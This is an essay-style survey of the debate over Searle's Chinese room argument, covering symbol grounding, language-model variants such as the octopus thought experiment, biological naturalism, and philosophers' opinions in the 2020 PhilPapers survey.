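Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would go from symbols to more symbols without ever reaching what they are about. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, and he proposed a hybrid system in which neural networks connect symbols to what a robot senses and does. Over the following decade, he and his collaborators published on how such networks learn categories and how a creature with some grounded words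 could learn others from descriptions alone. Harnad says that Searle's argument led him towards this work.

The grounding problem is still discussed, although the programs that prompted it are now obsolete. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) introduces grounded meaning through Harnad and Searle, and combines their examples by putting Harnad's dictionary inside Searle's room. *Agentic Large Language Models* also presents doubts about machine understanding by moving from Searle to Harnad, and then to the claim that no amount of training on text alone can teach a system what words mean. Harnad also credits Searle with helping to open up "embodied cognition" and "situated robotics", which study minds as part of a body that interacts with its surroundings. That is one participant's impression, and the embodied approach had other sources, including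 Dreyfus.

A similar claim about philosophy is harder to support. From the late 1970s, some philosophers tried to explain in causal terms how a state of a brain or a machine could be about something. On the simplest version, a creature has a concept of kiwis if some state inside it is connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. Fred Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed theories of this general kind. Cole mentions their work in summing up developments since 1980, but he doesn't say that Searle caused it. His survey also gives a reason to doubt that Searle did, since Dennis Stampe published a theory along these lines in 1977.

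Of these philosophers, Fodor is the most likely to have been influenced by the argument. His 1980 commentary left open which causal connections would give a robot beliefs, and he spent much of the next two decades trying to specify them. But he was already one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind and would have needed an answer anyway. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, since people do the adding with them. Unlike Searle, he concluded that a state has real content only if it has the right history of learning or natural selection, which most machines lack but some could acquire. The argument was a hard case on which these philosophers could test their theories, but there is little evidence that it led them to start developing those theories.

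Block thought Searle's arguments failed but granted that they succeed in "sharpening our understanding of the nature of intentionality". They prompted debate about Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality. A written sentence has derived intentionality because it is about something only because people interpret it, whereas a belief has original intentionality and needs no interpreter. Searle held that a computer's states have only derived intentionality. Fodor, who disagreed with him about much else, accepted the distinction. Dennett rejected it and said that all intentionality is derived, including ours.

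### Language models

Schank himself eventually came close to Searle's position. Cole reports that by 2015 Schank was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". Soon after large language models arrived, their critics devised new versions of the Chinese room.

The best-known recent variant of Searle's thought experiment, by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, dates from 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to use some sticks for defence, it can't give a useful answer. In the same year, Bender compared a language model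 to someone locked in a library of Thai books who knows neither the language nor its alphabet. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish-language paper, notes the resemblance to Searle's argument.

Searle grants the machine perfect answers and denies that it understands them, so no performance could count against his argument. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expected their octopus to fail. Today's language models give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, which weakens the case for expecting failure, although they were trained on vastly more text than two people's messages.

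Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, a paper written as a conversation with GPT-4, denied that ChatGPT understands but admitted that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding. He guesses that much of the explanation lies in language itself. The people who wrote the training text had words that were connected to the world, and he suggests that at a large enough scale the structure of what they wrote preserves much of what they knew. He thinks the model lacks both such a connection, which a robot body might supply, and the feeling of understanding, which he doubts anyone can explain even in people.

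Others have reached similar conclusions without appealing to feeling. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models get round the grounding problem instead of solving it, because people supply whatever connection the models' words have to the world. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* also treats text-only models as ungrounded, but allows that models that take in images and other signals have a "shallow" understanding. It regards understanding as a matter of degree that behaviour can reveal. Searle would have rejected both the shallow understanding and the behavioural test. By contrast, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argued that large language models could be plausible models of human language understanding despite their lack of grounding.

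In 2026 Harnad went further, writing in the blog post *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* that he is as confident that language models don't feel as he is that people and most animals do. He says this confidence comes from empathy rather than argument. But he also observes that humans never evolved protection against being fooled by a non-human that talks, because until now they had never met one. If so, empathy is a poor guide to whether chatbots feel, whichever answer it suggests, and the 1980 argument, which doesn't depend on empathy, is the better reason for his view.

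### The return of biological naturalism

Hauser, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names two key claims in Searle's original case, that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics and that brains cause minds. Most of the debate has been about the first. Searle developed the second into biological naturalism, the view that processes in the brain cause conscious states and that those states are themselves features of the brain, at a higher level than single neurons.

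The philosopher Margaret Boden complained that Searle had not specified the brain's causal powers. Cole argues that Searle's view makes it hard to see why understanding evolved. Natural selection works on behaviour, and Searle says that a system could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything, so understanding would bring no advantage. Searle could answer that only living cells were available to evolution, and that in cells the behaviour is accompanied by understanding. But he would then need to explain what is special about cells.

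In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a target article in the journal that published Searle's argument, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends the idea that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His main argument is that a brain has no sharp line between software and hardware. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical spikes that neurons fire also protect the cell from harmful by-products of its metabolism. If what a brain does is this closely tied to what it is made of, there may be no separate program for a computer to run.

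Seth attacks the same assumption as Harnad, that the physical details don't matter, but he uses physiology instead of a thought experiment. He says his arguments do not disprove the computational view, and he thinks conscious machines become more plausible as they become more like brains or living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to life. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls the article probably the most developed defence of a position its writer had thought poorly motivated. Block has replied with a paper whose title includes the phrase "a speculative argument against consciousness in AI", and in 2026 he published another on whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. Seth also reached a wider audience with an essay on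 "the mythology of conscious AI", which won the 2025 Berggruen prize, as Gardels (2026) reported in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*.

All this revives Searle's conclusion more than his argument. Seth's case depends little on the Chinese room, because it is about consciousness, whereas the man in the room was supposed to lack understanding. Seth mentions the distinction between syntax and semantics only in a list of further considerations.

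### Whether functionalism recovered

The philosopher Julian Baggini wrote in 2009 that Searle had damaged functionalism so badly with a single argument that "many would argue it has never recovered". Baggini attributed the view that functionalism never recovered to others, and other writers have repeated the line to show how much Searle achieved.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that functionalism never recovered. Sixteen years later Seth described functionalism, and its computational version in particular, as "widely accepted both explicitly and implicitly". He was about to attack the doctrine and had some reason to make it sound powerful, but he gives a concrete example. An influential 2023 review by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues of whether AI systems could be conscious took computational functionalism as its working assumption, which would be a strange choice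 if the doctrine had never recovered.

Philosophers did lose some of their early confidence in functionalism, but Searle's argument was not the only reason. Block published his thought experiment about a nation of telephone callers two years before the Chinese room appeared, and philosophers were also asking whether two people could have the same functional states and see colours differently. Fodor himself came to think, independently of Searle's argument, that computation could not explain how people infer the best explanation of what they observe.

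### After Searle's death

Searle died in 2025, and the early comments were more about the man than the argument. In these remarks, Block and the philosopher Colin McGinn disagreed about Searle's motives without addressing whether he was right about the Chinese room. Block called him "a pugilistic philosopher, much more interested in winning than in truth". McGinn replied indignantly in *Block on Searle* that Searle wanted to win because of what he took to be true, and praised him as an effective critic of other people's views.

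A commenter on McGinn's post, who said he had been the AI professor at Washington University when Searle visited, recalled introducing Searle to an audience excited about the Chinese room. He told them that AI had made much more progress from Searle's earlier work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. By his account, Searle agreed and was glad to hear it.

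## What the disagreement turns on and where opinion stands

Philosophers would still disagree about the Chinese room even if they agreed on what the man's case implies about the whole system. They disagree about whether a person can understand something without being aware of it, which affects how far to trust the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese. Some critics also doubt that an imagined case can settle anything when Searle says so little about how the program works.

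### Whether understanding has to be conscious

In 1980 Searle called it "quite obvious" that he wouldn't understand Chinese in the room, since the characters would mean nothing to him. He treats this report as final, and Harnad thinks the argument requires him to. Harnad writes that the argument's force "depends completely" on understanding being a conscious state, which a person can notice and truthfully report. He calls this way of checking for a mind from the inside "Searle's Periscope". If Searle could understand Chinese without noticing, his report wouldn't be evidence that he didn't understand it.

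In his 2002 essay "Nixin' Goes to China", Hauser denies that the man's report settles whether he understands Chinese. According to Cole's summary, Hauser accuses Searle of a Cartesian bias for inferring that he really understands nothing from the fact that he seems to himself to understand nothing. Descartes made a similar mistake when he concluded that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the man's situation is far from normal, so he might understand Chinese without knowing it.

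Harnad concedes that Searle "really has no defense" against this reply, since it revises the notion of understanding, but he thinks Searle doesn't need one. People do know some things unconsciously; someone who can't recall a phone number may still be able to dial it. But Harnad says that exchanging letters for a lifetime in symbols one can't read would be more like sleepwalking, which is not what anyone means by understanding a language. He adds that unconscious mental states make sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, so a toaster can't have them.

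The point about toasters may rule out unconscious understanding in a computer, but not in the man, who is conscious. Harnad's only argument about the man is the comparison with sleepwalking, which relies on the ordinary meaning of "understand". That is a good reason to say that the man doesn't understand Chinese in the ordinary sense, but a weaker reason to say that nothing in his head plays the same role as understanding does in a Chinese speaker.

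There is some evidence that a person's spoken report can leave out comprehension that occurs in his own brain. Roger Sperry studied patients after surgeons had disconnected their brain hemispheres. According to Cole, both hemispheres showed some comprehension of language, but only one, typically the left, controlled speech. When such a patient says he didn't understand a word, his report may reflect only the hemisphere that controls speech. This gives Hauser limited support, because the silent hemisphere is living brain tissue and the experiments don't show that following rules could also produce comprehension that goes unreported.

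Restrepo, in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, goes further and argues that the man does understand Chinese. He notes that almost nobody on either side had questioned the man's ignorance, apart from Schank's co-author Robert Abelson in 1980. To keep English-speaking readers from mistaking their own ignorance of the script for the man's, Restrepo swaps the languages, so that a Chinese speaker who knows no English follows rules for answering in English. He proposes giving this man the tests that psychologists use to study comprehension. The man would distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. Given an ambiguous passage about someone called Rocky trying to break a lock, he would read it as a wrestling match or a prison escape, depending on the title. Like English speakers, he would recognise BIRD as a word faster after seeing ROBIN than after seeing XXXX. Restrepo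 argues that whatever explains these results in ordinary speakers probably explains them in him too.

But the man passes all these tests by stipulation, as Restrepo acknowledges, so they can't distinguish understanding from following a book that gives the same answers. A better test would be to ask the man in his own language what the English word "bank" means. Restrepo expects a correct answer, but only because he lets the rule book guide the man's replies in that language too. Searle's rules cover only Chinese questions, so if somebody asked him in English what one of the characters meant, he would say he had no idea.

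Searle came to put more weight on consciousness. In 2010 he said the argument shows that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", a conclusion that Cole says the 1980 version does not directly support. Chalmers thinks consciousness was the real issue all along. People who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can say that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

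Cole gives an example that challenges the link between understanding and consciousness. Suppose somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly say 12, but you consciously experience hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If your answers are always right, it is hard to see why the odd experience should be a reason to deny that you understood. But the example replaces one experience with another, so it doesn't show that a being with no experience at all could understand.

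If consciousness is what matters, an old objection also becomes harder for Searle to dismiss. Some of his first critics said that our only evidence that other people understand is their behaviour, and that we should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that the question was what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser replies that whether computers can think is itself a question about other minds. If how we know about other minds is beside the point, he says, it is hard to see how the Chinese room bears on whether computers think.

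### What the word covers

Winograd, whose program SHRDLU was one of Searle's examples, doubts that the question has an answer yet. In his essay for the 2002 collection, he says it isn't settled how "understand" applies to computers. On this view, two people could agree about everything that happens in the room and still disagree about whether to use the word. Steven Pinker put the point more bluntly in 1997, writing that Searle was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*" and that nothing scientific depended on it.

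Schank's original claim shows how much depends on the meaning of "understand". In 1978 he explained that when he said his program understood a story, he meant that it could build a causal chain representing the story's events. By that definition the program may well have understood, and Searle's man is no evidence against it. Searle was using the ordinary sense, in which someone who understands the word "hamburger" knows what a hamburger is.

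Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood some German. But he thought some cases clearly involved no understanding, and that the computer's understanding was "zero". Damper asks why the controversy has gone on for so long if the case is so clear. He recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling, the more he used them to solve problems, that he understood multiplication. He can't say when he stopped merely following rules. Damper admits that a child with a teacher is in a different position from a man who doesn't even know he is answering questions. A gradual change also doesn't mean there are no clear cases at either end. But when informed people disagree for decades about whether a case is clear, it probably isn't clear enough to support an argument on its own.

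### A case with the details left out

Damper thinks the Chinese room fails as a thought experiment because Searle describes it too thinly. He calls this fault "undersupposing", a term from Roy Sorensen's book on thought experiments. Someone who undersupposes leaves out details that matter, so readers supply their own without noticing and may end up arguing about different cases. Damper says Searle left out "everything", including how the program works, how it stores knowledge of the world and how it handles a question such as "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" Searle couldn't have supplied these details, because when Damper was writing nobody yet knew how to build a program that would pass the Turing test.

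Speed is one such detail. Dennett argued that a slow thinker is not intelligent, since anything that can't respond to its surroundings in time may well die. Pinker thought that we stop calling a computation understanding when it is slowed down, much as we would stop seeing light waves as light if they were slowed down. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, however, held that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought. Cole supports him, arguing that the existence of aliens who process information a thousand times faster than we do would have no bearing on whether we understand our own languages.

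To work at normal conversational speed, the man in the room would have to be very unlike a human. Restrepo starts from an estimate that ten billion neurons perform about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. If the man had to move one centimetre for each operation, he would cover 10<sup>11</sup> kilometres a second, more than 300,000 times the speed of light. Hofstadter complained that Searle invites readers to identify with a non-human that he "lightly passes off as a human". Damper adds that nobody knows what being such a creature would be like, so Searle can't claim to know that it would not understand.

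Preston dismissed such worries in his introduction to the anniversary collection. He compared the room to Einstein's request that we imagine riding on the front of a beam of light, which is also impossible. Damper replies that physicists, unlike philosophers of mind, have a well-tested theory to guide them when they imagine such cases. He also points out that Einstein's intuitions were sometimes wrong even in physics.

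In his 1980 commentary, Block had objected to the argument's reliance on intuition, saying that science can sometimes overrule our intuitions about what thinks. Other critics offered cases that suggest the opposite conclusion. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English. Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think once they learn that our heads are full of meat. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one.

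Searle can reasonably answer Damper that he left the program unspecified on purpose, because he thought his conclusion held for every program. If it does, the missing details can't matter. But critics such as Rey and Clark say they do matter, since on their theories a system understands only if it works in the right way. The reader's reaction to a vague case can't show that the details make no difference, so Searle needs his general premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The undersupposing charge therefore weakens the room as evidence for that premise, though it doesn't show that the premise is false.

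### Two encyclopedias

The two main encyclopedia surveys of the debate report that nobody has won it, although critics of Searle wrote both. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser calls the debate "inconclusive", with intuitions about the room "irremediably at loggerheads", but then sides with Hofstadter's scathing verdict on the argument. Much of his postscript argues against Searle, for instance that Searle's own view of the mind is most naturally read as a form of dualism. He remarks of Searle's denials that "perhaps he protests too much". Hauser suggests paying less attention to the thought experiment and more to Searle's derivation from premises. That would make the argument easier to analyse, but the third premise relies on the thought experiment, so assessing it would probably still involve intuitions about the room.

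Cole's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is longer and more neutral, but it gives a good deal of space to the virtual mind reply, which Cole helped to develop. He became a little more cautious across the archived editions. In the first, from March 2004, he wrote that Searle's failure to understand Chinese in the room "shows nothing about the limits of AI". In the current edition he says only that it doesn't show that no understanding is being created. In 2004 he also wrote that the issues "will not be settled" until people agree about the nature of meaning and consciousness. By the winter 2023 edition he had changed this to "may not be settled" and added that there was still "no consensus as to whether the argument is sound".

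Cole was slower to revise his examples of what computers can do. The 2004 edition opens with chess programs and programs that can hold a conversation. The winter 2020 edition adds self-driving vehicles and the assistants Alexa and Siri, and this passage was unchanged in winter 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. In the 2024 revision, Cole added language models that write essays and pass professional exams. He also added a section on advances in AI, where he quotes Damper, who in 2001 dismissed the imagined program as close to "science fiction".

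In the new section, Cole says that if such models diagnose disease, argue law and answer questions better than professionals do, it looks like sour grapes to insist that they understand nothing. He also reports that in 2024 ChatGPT told him it understood English words, but when he asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said that it did and that it "doesn't truly understand meaning". Cole concludes that "we are not there yet", because a system that denies understanding what it has just discussed would not pass the Turing test, though he thinks developers may fix this. The exchange is weak evidence either way about whether ChatGPT understands, since a chatbot's answers to such questions depend heavily on how its developers trained it. Searle's argument also relies on a self-report, but it comes from the man in the room, and we normally have reason to trust a person's word about whether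 he understands a language.

Cole changed his examples but not his overall verdict. In the 2024 revision, he repeats the passage about the lack of consensus and still discusses Siri and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson in the conclusion.

### What philosophers answered in 2020

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether the Chinese room understands. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world to take part in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of those who answered this question, 67.1% (692 people) accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, 17.8% (184) said that it does, and 14.9% (154) gave some other answer.

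The survey assigned this question to only a sixth of its participants, but others could choose to answer it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in it. Bourget and Chalmers also give figures that correct for this sort of bias and count skipped answers. On these figures, 59.6% say that the room doesn't understand and 14.2% say that it does. Both percentages are lower than the uncorrected ones, but the ratio is still roughly four to one.

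This seems to contradict Harnad's impression, two decades earlier, that an "overwhelming majority" thought the argument was "dead wrong". Harnad was judging from the journal commentaries, the online discussions and the published literature, not from a poll, and he said he was open to correction. People often write about a famous argument because they think they have found a mistake in it, so critics were probably more common in his sample than in philosophy departments.

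The larger reason is that the survey measured opinion on whether the room understands Chinese, not on whether Searle's argument succeeds. A philosopher can deny that the room understands Chinese and still think the argument fails. The Churchlands hold this position, as does anyone who thinks the program would need a robot body. Hauser's distinction between the two meanings of Strong AI also allows it, and Harnad's own majority included people who held it. The 17.8% who think the room understands presumably reject the argument, but the survey doesn't show how many of the 67.1% who think it doesn't understand accept the argument.

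The majority who deny that the room understands presumably includes many physicalists, since only 32.1% of respondents to the same survey rejected physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. Philosophers are also divided about intuition, the kind of evidence that Searle offers. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which philosophical methods are most useful or important, 49.5% accepted intuition-based philosophy and 29.0% rejected it.

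The survey can't show whether opinion about the room has changed, because the question was new in 2020 and the survey closed two years before ChatGPT appeared. Better chatbots shouldn't change anyone's opinion, because the room's answers in the thought experiment are already perfect, but they could change what people find plausible. The opinions that Cole collects from after 2022 differ widely. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in 2023 that chatbots understand part of what they say, in the way that people understand quantum mechanics when they can use the equations but can't explain why the equations are what they are. Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in the matter because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that language models run on, wrote in 2024 that the models had "learned to understand human language".

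### What evidence would help

Brain research could settle part of the dispute over consciousness. Cole thinks it would favour functionalism if it showed that consciousness depends on how information flows through networks of neurons, and Searle if it showed that consciousness depends on lower-level biology. He cites anaesthesia research suggesting that people lose consciousness when connections and information flow in the cortex break down, which fits functionalism slightly better. But anaesthetics act on living brains, so these results can't show whether a computer with the same flow of information would be conscious.

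Whether understanding has to be conscious is a separate question. Harnad's view implies that unconscious understanding must be brief and limited, as when someone can dial a phone number without being able to recall it. A person who could hold long, sensible conversations in a language while sincerely denying any knowledge of it would be strong evidence against this view. Harnad says automatic writing, a neurological condition in which people write without meaning to, is nothing like this. Even if such a case were found, people would still have to decide whether to call it understanding. Simon and Eisenstadt asked for a definition of the word that comes with a test. Without one, new facts about brains or programs will not settle Winograd's doubt.

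Damper's diagnosis is easier to check. If people disagree about the room because they imagine different programs, they should start to agree once they have the same real program in front of them. Language models come close to providing one, since researchers can inspect every number in a publicly released model. Yet people still disagree about whether such models understand, which suggests that missing details were only part of the problem. Damper could reply that a list of numbers doesn't explain how a model arrives at a sensible answer, so the detail that matters is still missing. A good explanation of how these models work would test that reply, because any remaining disagreement would have to come from something other than the gaps in Searle's story.
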